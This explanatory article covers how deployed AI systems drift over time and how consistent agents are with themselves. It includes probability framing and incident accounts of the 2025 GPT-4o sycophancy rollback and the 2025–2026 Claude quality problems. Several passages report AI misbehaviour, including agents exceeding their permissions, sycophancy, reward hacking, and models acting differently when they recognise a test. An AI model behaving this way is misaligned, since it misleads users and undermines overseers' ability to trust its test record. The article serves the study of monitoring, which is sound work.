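# Temporal drift and intra-agent consistency: monitoring whether deployed AI systems keep behaving as they did

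## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to drift, or to be consistent with itself?

Companies usually test an AI system before they release it and then rely on the results for months, during which its behaviour may change. *Temporal drift* is a lasting change in how a system behaves on comparable inputs. *Intra-agent consistency* is the degree to which one agent (an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text) behaves similarly in relevantly similar cases, across repeated runs, wordings, settings and dates. To detect drift, people compare later behaviour with a *baseline*, which is either a record of earlier behaviour or a written standard. This comparison is difficult because AI systems mostly don't give the same output every time, even for the same input.

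Suppose an operator sends a customer-service agent the identical refund request many times, and the agent approves it in 90% of runs. Two runs picked at random then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though nothing in the system has changed. If the operator then installs an update and the approval rate for that request falls to 80%, the agent has drifted, and 100 more of every 1,000 customers who send the request are refused. No single case could reveal this drift, because the agent also refused some requests before the update, and a refusal is only twice as likely after it. Comparing one run from before the update with one from after doesn't reveal it either, since they disagree 26% of the time, compared with 18% for two runs from before.

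Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 50 models. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of usable pairs. Averages were far more stable. Across 35 items that recurred in different questionnaires, the models' mean scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.915.

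### Behaviour as a probability distribution

A single output is weak evidence of how a system behaves, so it helps to treat behaviour as a probability distribution. Pₜ(y | x, c) is the probability that the system gives output y to input x in context c on date t. The context is any other information available to the system, such as the conversation so far or the customer's record. For the refund request, Pₜ(approve | x, c) is 0.9 before the update and 0.8 after it. Two other distributions describe the world around the system. Dₜ(x) is the mix of inputs that arrive, and Dₜ(y* | x) is the relation between an input and its correct output y*.

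| Term | What varies | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variation | Single outputs, by chance, while P stays fixed | Ten identical requests in one afternoon bring nine approvals and one refusal |
| Temporal drift | P itself, lastingly, for the same x and c | The approval rate falls from 90% to 80% after an update |
| Data drift | Dₜ(x), whether or not the system changes | After the holidays, more customers write in without a receipt |
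| Concept drift | Dₜ(y* \| x), so that an unchanged system errs more often | The company cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, and the agent still approves returns on day 20 |
| Intra-agent consistency | How alike the agent's actions are over similar x, c and t | "I want my money back" and "please refund me" get the same treatment |

Data drift can look exactly like temporal drift. Suppose the agent approves 90% of requests that come with a receipt and 40% of those without. While every customer has a receipt, the overall approval rate is 90%. If one request in five then arrives without a receipt, the overall rate falls to 80% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), the same fall that the update produced, even though the agent has not changed. To avoid confusing the two, an operator can use a *probe set*, a fixed collection of test inputs sent to the system repeatedly. A probe set does not reveal concept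 drift, though. When the return window shrinks, an unchanged agent gives the same answers to the same probes, but some of those answers are now wrong.

If a second AI model grades the answers, a change in that model can also spoil the comparison. Testers can check for this by having it grade a *frozen reference* too, meaning an unchanged model or item whose score should stay the same. The system being tested may also detect the test and behave differently, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

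Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) define drift more formally in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey of methods for monitoring data streams. They say a stream drifts exactly when time and data are statistically dependent. By this definition, the refund agent drifts if someone who already knows the input and the context could predict the output better by also knowing the date. They also classify drift by how it unfolds. Drift is abrupt when the change happens all at once, as with an update that reaches everyone at the same time, and incremental when the distribution moves smoothly from old to new. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, as when a provider sends a growing share of traffic to a new version. Old patterns can also return seasonally. Hinder and colleagues warn that two samples from the same source over the same period can differ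 in whether they show drift merely because their sampling frequencies differ. For example, a tester who probes an agent only on Mondays will miss odd behaviour that occurs at weekends.

Consistency takes more judgement to define than drift, because someone has to decide which cases are relevantly similar. An agent that approves a $20 refund and refers a $2,000 one to a manager is following a sensible rule, but one whose decisions depend on the customer's name is inconsistent. An agent can also be consistent within each day and still drift over time. If it approves every request until 31 March and refuses every request from 1 April, its approval rate falls from 100% to zero.

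A comparison of an agent's runs should cover its *trajectory*, the sequence of steps and tool calls it takes on a task, as well as its final decision. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a refund agent that can confirm receipt of the returned item, restock it and pay the customer. On some attempts it does all three, and on others it only pays. The customer sees the same outcome either way, but the shop's stock records may be wrong if the agent skipped the other steps. Classical software testing assumes that a repeated test gives the same or a predictably equivalent result. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, conclude from a mapping of 262 papers that testers of agents must instead establish how much variation is acceptable. Variation can also be useful. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) treats disagreement between runs as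 a sign that the agent is uncertain. Formal scores exist for measuring consistency between runs, but they require many runs of the same task.

### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

A customer never deals with a bare model. The *deployed system* is everything that shapes what users get: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, memory, filters, routing and serving software. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to it into layers:

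- **The model.** Further training changes the weights, and so does quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision.
- **The harness and serving.** The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and settings. Changes here include a new system prompt, a different safety filter, altered retrieval of documents, or a routing rule that sends some requests to another model.
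- **The user-facing surface.** A company's chatbot may behave differently from its API (the interface through which other software calls the model), and a provider may swap models in the middle of a session.

The weights are only one entry on that list, and experiments that hold them fixed show how much the other entries can matter. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents damaged correct work after being falsely accused of mistakes. With the model Grok-4.5, the damage rate was 27.30% under the harness Claude Code and 43.14% under another, OpenCode. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% whatever the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking conduct rules, using 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly under a harness with a reviewer and 82.1% when it could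 reach the bank's policy only through search. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. A test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that they do is only suggestive.

Changing a single setting can change how a system behaves. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level increased its average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4, with the same weights and harness.

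Freezing the harness as well does not guarantee consistent behavior. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on agents in credit pipelines, every version of the harness carries a cryptographic digest so that an auditor can verify each change the operator made. The digest covers only those changes, so an agent with an identical harness can still behave differently if the company hosting the model replaces the model or a tool returns different data.

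A model can also change while its API name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that the model behind DeepSeek's API name deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A careful user therefore wants a *snapshot*, a dated model version that its provider says will not change. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero can reduce sampling variation within one snapshot, but it does not prevent the provider from replacing that snapshot. A *silent update* is a change that materially affects users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts, even if the weights stay the same.

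### Consistent with whom, and with what?

Measurement specialists have long distinguished two kinds of agreement. *How much habituation is enough?*, an article on reliability in behavioural research, separates the error of one observer who measures the same thing repeatedly from the discrepancy between different observers. The same distinction applies to AI. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), several language models each rated answers to 30 questions three times. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7's repeated ratings scored 0.92 (on 28 of the questions, since a content filter blocked two), and GPT-5's scored 0.76. These figures don't measure whether the models agree with one another, since two graders can each be perfectly consistent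 and still disagree about every answer.

Whether a single agent counts as consistent with itself depends on which cases the tester compares. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives Llama-405B a consistency score of 0.348 for repeated attempts at the same task and 0.071 across different tasks. The agent's behaviour is fairly repeatable within a task but varies much more between tasks. How worrying this is depends on whether the tasks are similar in relevant ways, since different tasks may well call for different approaches.

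The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Lassiter and Bent define agent drift as progressive deviation from an agent's original behaviour, performance, decision-making or intent, so their baseline is the agent's own past. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) instead uses a standard, a set of reference paths that are faithful to the task. Drift begins at the step of a single run after which the agent's actions no longer match any of these paths. *Goal drift* is also defined against a standard, as an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given.

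An agent can drift by one of the two baselines while staying consistent by the other, so neither drift nor consistency is good or bad in itself. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that exceed their permissions. Over four runs of the tests, each model's rate of overstepping had a standard deviation below 0.02, and tasks that triggered overstepping at least once did so in roughly 83–86% of runs. These agents had drifted from what they were permitted to do, but they were very consistent with their own earlier runs. Conversely, when an update corrects a refund agent that had always approved late returns against company policy, the agent departs from its past behaviour and moves toward the standard.

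### Where the two ideas come from

The study of concept drift began with programs that learn from a stream of examples. In *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) used weather to illustrate the problem. A low barometer reading sometimes means rain and sometimes does not, which is noise. But for months after a volcanic eruption, good indicators of rain may become poor ones and vice versa, which is drift. When a forecast fails, the learner has to decide whether the case is noise or the relation has begun to change. The refund operator who looks at one unexpected refusal faces the same decision. Schlimmer and Granger's program, STAGGER, counted the different ways its rules succeeded and failed, and used changes in the pattern of errors to tell drift from noise. When they tested it on a concept whose definition they changed twice, its performance fell immediately after each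 change, and it then learned the new definition.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) later split the problem into parts by factoring the joint probability of inputs X and correct answers y at time t as Pₜ(X, y) = Pₜ(X) × Pₜ(y | X). Either factor can change alone, or both can change together. Data drift is a change in Pₜ(X), and concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in Pₜ(y | X).

An early measure of consistency comes from psychology. Test–retest reliability, which psychometricians developed in the early twentieth century, is the correlation between people's scores on two administrations of the same test. It assumes that the trait stays fixed between them. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, derives that when the trait changes, the correlation equals the stability of the trait multiplied by the reliability of the test. The correlation alone therefore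 cannot separate real change from noise. A correlation of 0.72, for example, can come from a good test (reliability 0.9) of a trait that shifted somewhat (stability 0.8), or from a poorer test (reliability 0.72) of a trait that did not shift at all. For comparison, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites retest reliabilities of 0.76–0.84 over eight weeks for a well-validated human personality inventory.

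Part of this is easier with language models than with people, who remember the first test. A tester can put the same question to a model a hundred times in an hour, each time in a fresh session. The spread of those answers estimates sampling variation alone, and a second batch a month later can show whether the distribution has changed. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), on simulated survey respondents, avoids the term "test–retest" because its immediate re-runs isolate the noise of generation, while human retests also pick up change over time. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record the model version and the date of every query, and lists silent provider updates among the reasons studies fail to replicate. He also sees a deeper problem with applying test–retest methods to language models, because they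 lack the stable traits that psychometric theory assumes in a respondent.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Writers use "drift" to mean different things. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for run-to-run variation, which most definitions of drift exclude. Lassiter and Bent use "temporal drift" for the decay of an agent's spatial memory over long tasks.

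The older literature also uses terms inconsistently. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists "virtual drift", "covariate drift", "sampling shift" and "feature change" as names for a change in the inputs alone, and "concept shift" as a name for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Learning under Concept Drift* lists "concept shift" as another name for any kind of concept drift, and Hinder and colleagues note that some authors use it only for abrupt changes. "Intra-agent consistency" is not a standard term in the main governance frameworks, which mostly refer to reliability, reproducibility or performing as intended.

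## Why does it matter whether an AI agent is consistent with itself?

Consistency matters for four reasons, though it does not make an agent good. Past tests are evidence about an agent's present behaviour only if that behaviour has stayed much the same. People can rely on an agent only if they can predict what it will do. Fairness requires an agent to treat like cases alike. Auditors need to be able to reproduce and explain an agent's decisions.

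### Past tests and present trust

Suppose a shop tests its refund agent in January and still relies on the agent in June. The shop is assuming four things: the agent did well on the tests, it still responds in much the same way to the same requests, the requests arriving in June resemble the test requests, and the answers that were correct in January are still correct. Temporal drift changes the agent's responses, data drift changes the incoming requests, and concept drift changes which answers are correct, so each makes one of these assumptions false.

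The agent can change a little without its failure rate rising much. For any one request, the total variation distance between its January and June behaviour is the most that the probability of any set of outputs changed between the two months. If d is the average of this distance over the test requests, the agent's failure rate on those requests cannot have risen by more than d. For example, if it failed 2% of the tests in January and d is at most 0.03, it fails at most 5% of them in June. It makes sense to compute d over decisions rather than wording, because an update that rephrased every message would push a wording-based d towards 1 even if every customer got the same refund as before.

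Most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance. Annette Baier held that people we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on, such as an alarm clock, can only disappoint us (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). On "risk-assessment" views, to trust someone is just to see little risk in relying on them, and the main question is whether their motivation will last. Critics reply that motives matter too. The encyclopedia describes an employer who treats women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could have a perfectly consistent test record.

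The argument from past tests requires only reliance, not trust, so it applies even if software can neither betray anyone nor be betrayed. The encyclopedia also notes that the more people monitor and constrain someone, perhaps beyond some threshold, the less they trust that person. In these terms, a company that checks its agent every day is relying on it rather than trusting it.

### Planning around an agent

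Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that relying on something means planning on it happening, which does not require certainty. A shop that knows its agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests can hire enough people to handle the complaints. If the rate swings between 0% and 20% from week to week, the shop can't tell how many people it needs. The argument from prediction therefore supports requiring a stable distribution of outcomes, which may still involve a good deal of chance. How much chance is tolerable depends on who is planning. A 90% approval rate is useful to a shop with thousands of requests, but much less useful to a customer who has one request and is about to spend the money.

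Some philosophers connect steadiness over time with integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on integrity lists several accounts, including integrity as maintaining one's identity and integrity as moral purpose. On the identity account, someone who counts honesty among her defining principles has to keep acting honestly. A swindler who stays committed to swindling would seem to meet the same condition, which is a reason to require moral purpose as well. Principles also make behaviour easier to predict. If a stranger is committed to common decency, people can expect her to behave decently in circumstances where they have never seen her act. Similarly, an AI agent that follows stable principles would be easier to predict in new situations than one that merely repeats familiar answers.

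### Treating like cases alike

If an agent decides two cases differently when they are alike in every relevant respect, the person who does worse has reason to complain. Finding this fault requires comparing decisions. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) use that observation as the basis of a proposal for training language models. Developers mostly train models by scoring answers one at a time, but some failures are visible only when answers are compared. A March 2026 preprint of the paper gives an example about the food additive MSG. One user suggests that it is safe, another suggests that it is harmful, and the model agrees with both. This is *sycophancy*, the tendency to shift answers towards what the user seems to believe.

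Their remedy is to score groups of answers with a consistency function, φ. In the simplest case, someone specifies a relation R between inputs and a relation S that should then hold between outputs. φ is −1 if R holds and S does not, and 0 otherwise. For the MSG questions, R is "the same question with a different hint about the user's opinion" and S is "the same answer". For bias, the two inputs contain the same query q but different user backgrounds, b and b′, that are irrelevant to the task. The model should give any answer y about the same probability in both cases, so P(y | b, q) ≈ P(y | b′, q).

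A refund agent that approves 90% of identical requests from every group would satisfy that condition, since nobody's background worsens their odds. It would still refuse one customer in ten for no reason. A lottery may be a fair way to share three tickets among ten fans, but a customer who is entitled to a refund is owed the refund, and an equal chance of getting one isn't enough. Similarly, if two requests differ only in that one was sent before an update and the other after it, both customers have an equally good claim.

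### Decisions that an auditor can reproduce and explain

To find out why an agent refused a request, an auditor can run the case again with one fact changed. This method assumes that any change in the outcome is due to that fact, but the outcome can also change by chance. With the earlier approval rates (90% with a receipt, 40% without), an auditor who runs one request of each kind will see an approval with the receipt and a refusal without it only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). She needs repeated runs on the version of the system that made the original decision.

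An agent's stated reasons should also match its behaviour. Pres and colleagues describe a way to test this. If a model's written reasoning gives a missing receipt as the decisive fact, supplying the receipt should change the answer. They think a model that could explain itself consistently would be worth having in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate. They also warn that plausible explanations easily persuade people, and that consistency between explanation and behaviour does not guarantee honesty. Models' general descriptions of themselves are even weaker evidence of how they behave. Pres and colleagues cite studies in which models reported well-behaved traits on questionnaires but did not reliably show them in later tasks.

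### Does agreement between runs mean that the answer is right?

None of these four arguments implies that a consistent agent is correct, but many monitoring methods assume some link between consistency and correctness. Two studies give very different impressions of that link.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested three models on 100 hard questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agent could search for documents, read one, or submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 3,000 runs. For each question, the study counted the different sequences of actions in a model's ten runs.

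| Model | Accuracy with at most two action paths | Accuracy with six or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% (79 questions) | 43.3% (9 questions) |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% (70 questions) | 25.0% (10 questions) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% (25 questions) | 60.0% (29 questions) |

The gap is large for every model, although for two of them the inconsistent group is tiny. Difficulty probably explains part of it. Llama averaged 3.4 steps on questions where all ten runs took the same path, and 7.8 on questions where they took nine or more paths. Hard questions take more steps, and each extra step is another chance to diverge or go wrong. So making an agent more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. The study does report that Llama did better at temperature zero (82.8% against 77.4%), but that test used only 20 questions, and the 77.4% is identical to Llama's result on all 100.

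Even here, checking for agreement would be a poor way to find most of the errors. Multiplying out the figures in the table gives about 120 of Claude's 181 wrong answers, and 139 of GPT-4o's 260, on questions with at most two paths. Accuracy on those questions was high, but there were so many of them that they still produced most of the mistakes.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), a later study by the same researcher, tested agents that repair software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick attempted each of 50 bug reports five times. The reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real Python projects, and a patch counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% of its patches passed. It submitted five failing patches on 19 of the 50 tasks, compared with 33 for Llama 4, 7 for Claude and 4 for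 Gemini.

Often the agent had misread the bug report the same way each time. In one case, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting a type of data, and the fix was to remove the four lines responsible. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. GPT-5 made the same mistake. An operator who checked only whether the agent finished and submitted something would have seen no failures.

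However, how healthy the agents looked depends on what the operator compares. GPT-5's failed patches for the same task had an average textual overlap of 0.27, against 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks, so they were variations on one idea rather than copies. Claude had the least similar patches of the four models and solved the most tasks (65% of runs). Mehta also acknowledges that the project tests are imperfect. If a test rejected a valid fix, an agent that produced that fix every time would appear to fail every time.

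### How both results can hold

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides error into *bias*, which repeats from run to run, and *variance*, which changes. If an agent solves a task with probability p and each failure counts as an error of 1, the expected error, 1 − p, is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Two runs get the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 both when the agent always succeeds (p = 1) and when it always fails (p = 0). Agreement between runs therefore shows that variance is low, but not whether bias is high or low.

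Whether agreement between runs is good evidence of a right answer therefore depends on how often the agent is consistently right and how often it is consistently wrong. In the coding study, Claude passed the tests in all five runs on 27 tasks and submitted failing patches in all five on 7, so an operator who saw five matching results could have been fairly confident in them. Llama 4 had only 45 successful runs in total, so it could have passed all five runs on at most 9 tasks, and it failed all five on 33. Five matching results from Llama 4 would have been wrong about four times in five.

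Longer work seems to increase the share of error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues, who generally took at least 30 samples per question, found this on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The other two studies fit this pattern. The HotpotQA agent varied most on long tasks, and in the coding study shorter runs were weakly associated with five failed patches (r = −0.26). An agent that settles early on a wrong reading of the task has little reason to explore.

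For short factual questions, repeated errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. They also tested a detector that flags answers when samples disagree in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

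A second model can help catch self-consistent errors, but it can't replace an external test of whether the answer is right. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The overlap was much greater in the coding study. On about half of the tasks where either GPT-5 or Llama 4 produced five failed patches, both did. Eight of the 50 tasks were never solved by any model.

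### Can training for consistency make a model worse?

If agents can be consistently wrong, rewarding consistency could entrench their faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on open models they had trained to misbehave, using seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. The methods reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in 63% of runs. They reduced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task such as giving risky financial advice leads to broadly harmful behaviour, in 72%. They reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and made it worse more often than that.

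Africa and Mani suggest that the difference lies in how consistent each fault is. A model can hack a test in many ways, so its hacks rarely match. A sycophantic model simply agrees with what it is told, even that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Training a model to be consistent therefore tends to reduce the hacks and reinforce the sycophancy. The danger may be smaller in the models that companies release. For Llama 3.1, the training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base models but barely changed it in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

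Pres and colleagues accept that a consistent agent can still behave badly. A refund agent that refuses everybody treats all customers the same, so it gets a perfect φ on every test of equal treatment. They therefore propose training for consistency alongside the usual rewards for helpful answers. They also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency might give a model a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave strategically. They don't consider this decisive, because a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee. But that reply holds only if the model describes itself honestly, and a strategic model might not.

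### Which differences need a reason?

Updates can correct mistakes, and the four arguments don't require operators to stop updating their agents. They require operators to test an agent again after a change, because the old results no longer apply, and to notify people who had planned around the old behaviour. If the agent used to refuse valid requests, fairness may also require operators to reconsider the requests of the customers it refused.

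A consistent agent can still give different people different answers. Pres and colleagues distinguish *invariance*, where a change in the input should leave the output alone, from *equivariance*, where it should change the output in a corresponding way. Good judgment needs both. For example, a refund agent's decision should depend on the date of purchase but not on the customer's name. An agent that ignored the date as well would be rigid, and it is still an open question how far training for consistency produces this kind of rigidity.

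Creative work can call for variety. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, though they may still want all of them to fit the brief and avoid false claims. The coding study suggests that variety can be harmless in practical work too, since the model with the most varied patches also fixed the most bugs.

A difference in treatment needs a reason when it denies someone a thing they have a claim to, exposes them to a risk, or upsets a plan they reasonably made. The reason should be a fact about the case or the rules that the operator would state openly and apply to everyone. No reason is necessary when all the possible outputs are acceptable and nobody loses by getting one rather than another. For a shop that accepts returns within 14 days, this gives the following results:

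| What differs between two requests | May the refund decision differ? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the wording | No, though the agent may phrase its reply differently |
| The customer's name or background | No |
| The customer has asked for short replies | No, but the length of the reply should |
| One purchase was 10 days ago, the other 20 | Yes, because the return window has closed on the second |
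| The shop announced a new return window in between | Yes, if the new window changes the answer |
| The provider updated the model in between | No, unless the earlier decision was a mistake |
| One request looks like a test | No |

In their March preprint, Pres and colleagues allow a model to adapt to a user's values and style, but say it should learn these from what the user chooses to tell it and never infer them from protected attributes such as race. A customer's history is harder to classify. Ten returns in a month may be a sign of fraud, which is relevant to the refund, or of badly labelled sizes, which is not. The operator should decide whether history counts before looking at the agent's decisions, because afterwards it is easy to justify almost any difference between them.

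## What makes a system's behaviour change after release?

The refund agent in the earlier examples changed because its operator installed an update. The model's provider and the company hosting the model can also change parts of a deployed system, and the world around it changes too. Since 2025, companies have published accounts that trace particular changes in behaviour to retraining, faulty servers, default settings and system prompts. Outsiders who can only send questions and read the answers can often show that something changed, but they can rarely identify what it was.

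### Retraining

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text takes months and gives the model most of its abilities. Post-training shapes how the model responds to people. It costs much less than pre-training, so developers repeat it regularly. Two versions with the same abilities can therefore behave very differently.

GPT-4 was an early public example of a model's behaviour changing after release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions that OpenAI had dated March and June 2023. They gave each version 50 easy programming problems, asked for only the code, and submitted the responses unedited to an online judge that ran them against tests. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version.

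Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less able, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a rebuttal, argued that the experiment had measured behaviour rather than ability. The June version added the marks that chat windows use to display code, and the judge could not run answers that contained them. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code for a revision of the paper that October, the June version passed on 70% of the problems, while the March version stayed at 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to send only code. People reading the answers in a chat window would have seen an improvement, even though most of the answers would have failed in a company's software that ran them automatically.

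The rebuttal also criticised a test of arithmetic. The paper had first asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The revision added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. But the June version called almost every number composite, which is right half the time on an evenly mixed list. It had also stopped writing out its working, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. According to the rebuttal, the March version had only been guessing too, usually that a number was prime. That is probably an overstatement, because the March version correctly identified about 70% of the composites in the revised test. The rebuttal used harder composites, with no factor below 30.

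Chen and colleagues also compared the changes with sampling variation. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, whereas two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed. The newer version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, so most of the change did not show up in average accuracy.

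Those experiments could not show what OpenAI had done to the model. OpenAI explained a later case itself in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the sixth under that name in about a year. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

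OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI thinks the new signals weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that combining them may have caused the harm. The company did not report an experiment that separated their effects.

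The tests before release had mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect if the fault was too much flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal signals had convinced it to act. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, "GPT-4o" had therefore been the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and the old model again.

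### Faults in the servers

Between August and early September 2025, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, gave worse answers to some users because of faults in the software that ran it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
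- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.
- **A compiler bug.** To save time, some servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into machine instructions, sometimes made this method lose the most probable token altogether. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic exposed it in late August by removing the workaround.

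None of this required changing the model's weights. To a user, the compiler bug would have looked much like sampling variation, since the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Misrouting was more persistent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, its later messages were likely to go there too. One person could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

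Anthropic took weeks to sort this out. Users began complaining in early August, but at first their reports looked like the usual complaints, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

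Anthropic's first public notice, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, described a much smaller problem, a single faulty rollout that had affected some requests to Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. He found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, and this time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a setting, a bug and a line in a system prompt. These problems affected the company's coding agent Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a tester who used only the API would have found nothing wrong.

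On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Many then reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company restored high effort on 7 April.

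Anthropic introduced the bug on 26 March. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, resuming it was slow and took a lot of computation, because the servers no longer held a stored copy of the conversation and had to process everything again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when such a session resumed, but the new code mistakenly deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also kept invalidating the stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

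On 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless a task needed more. The new model was wordy, and Anthropic had found no harm from the limit in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. On one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction, and the company withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic did not report how much scores on that evaluation vary from run to run, so it is hard to say how much the instruction contributed to the complaints.

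Lined up by date, the three changes look like this:

| Period in 2026 | What was wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Lower default effort | People who kept the default |
| 26 March–7 April | Lower default effort and deleted reasoning | The same people, and anyone who resumed a session after an hour |
| 7–10 April | Deleted reasoning | People who resumed a session after an hour |
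| 10–16 April | None of the three | Nobody |
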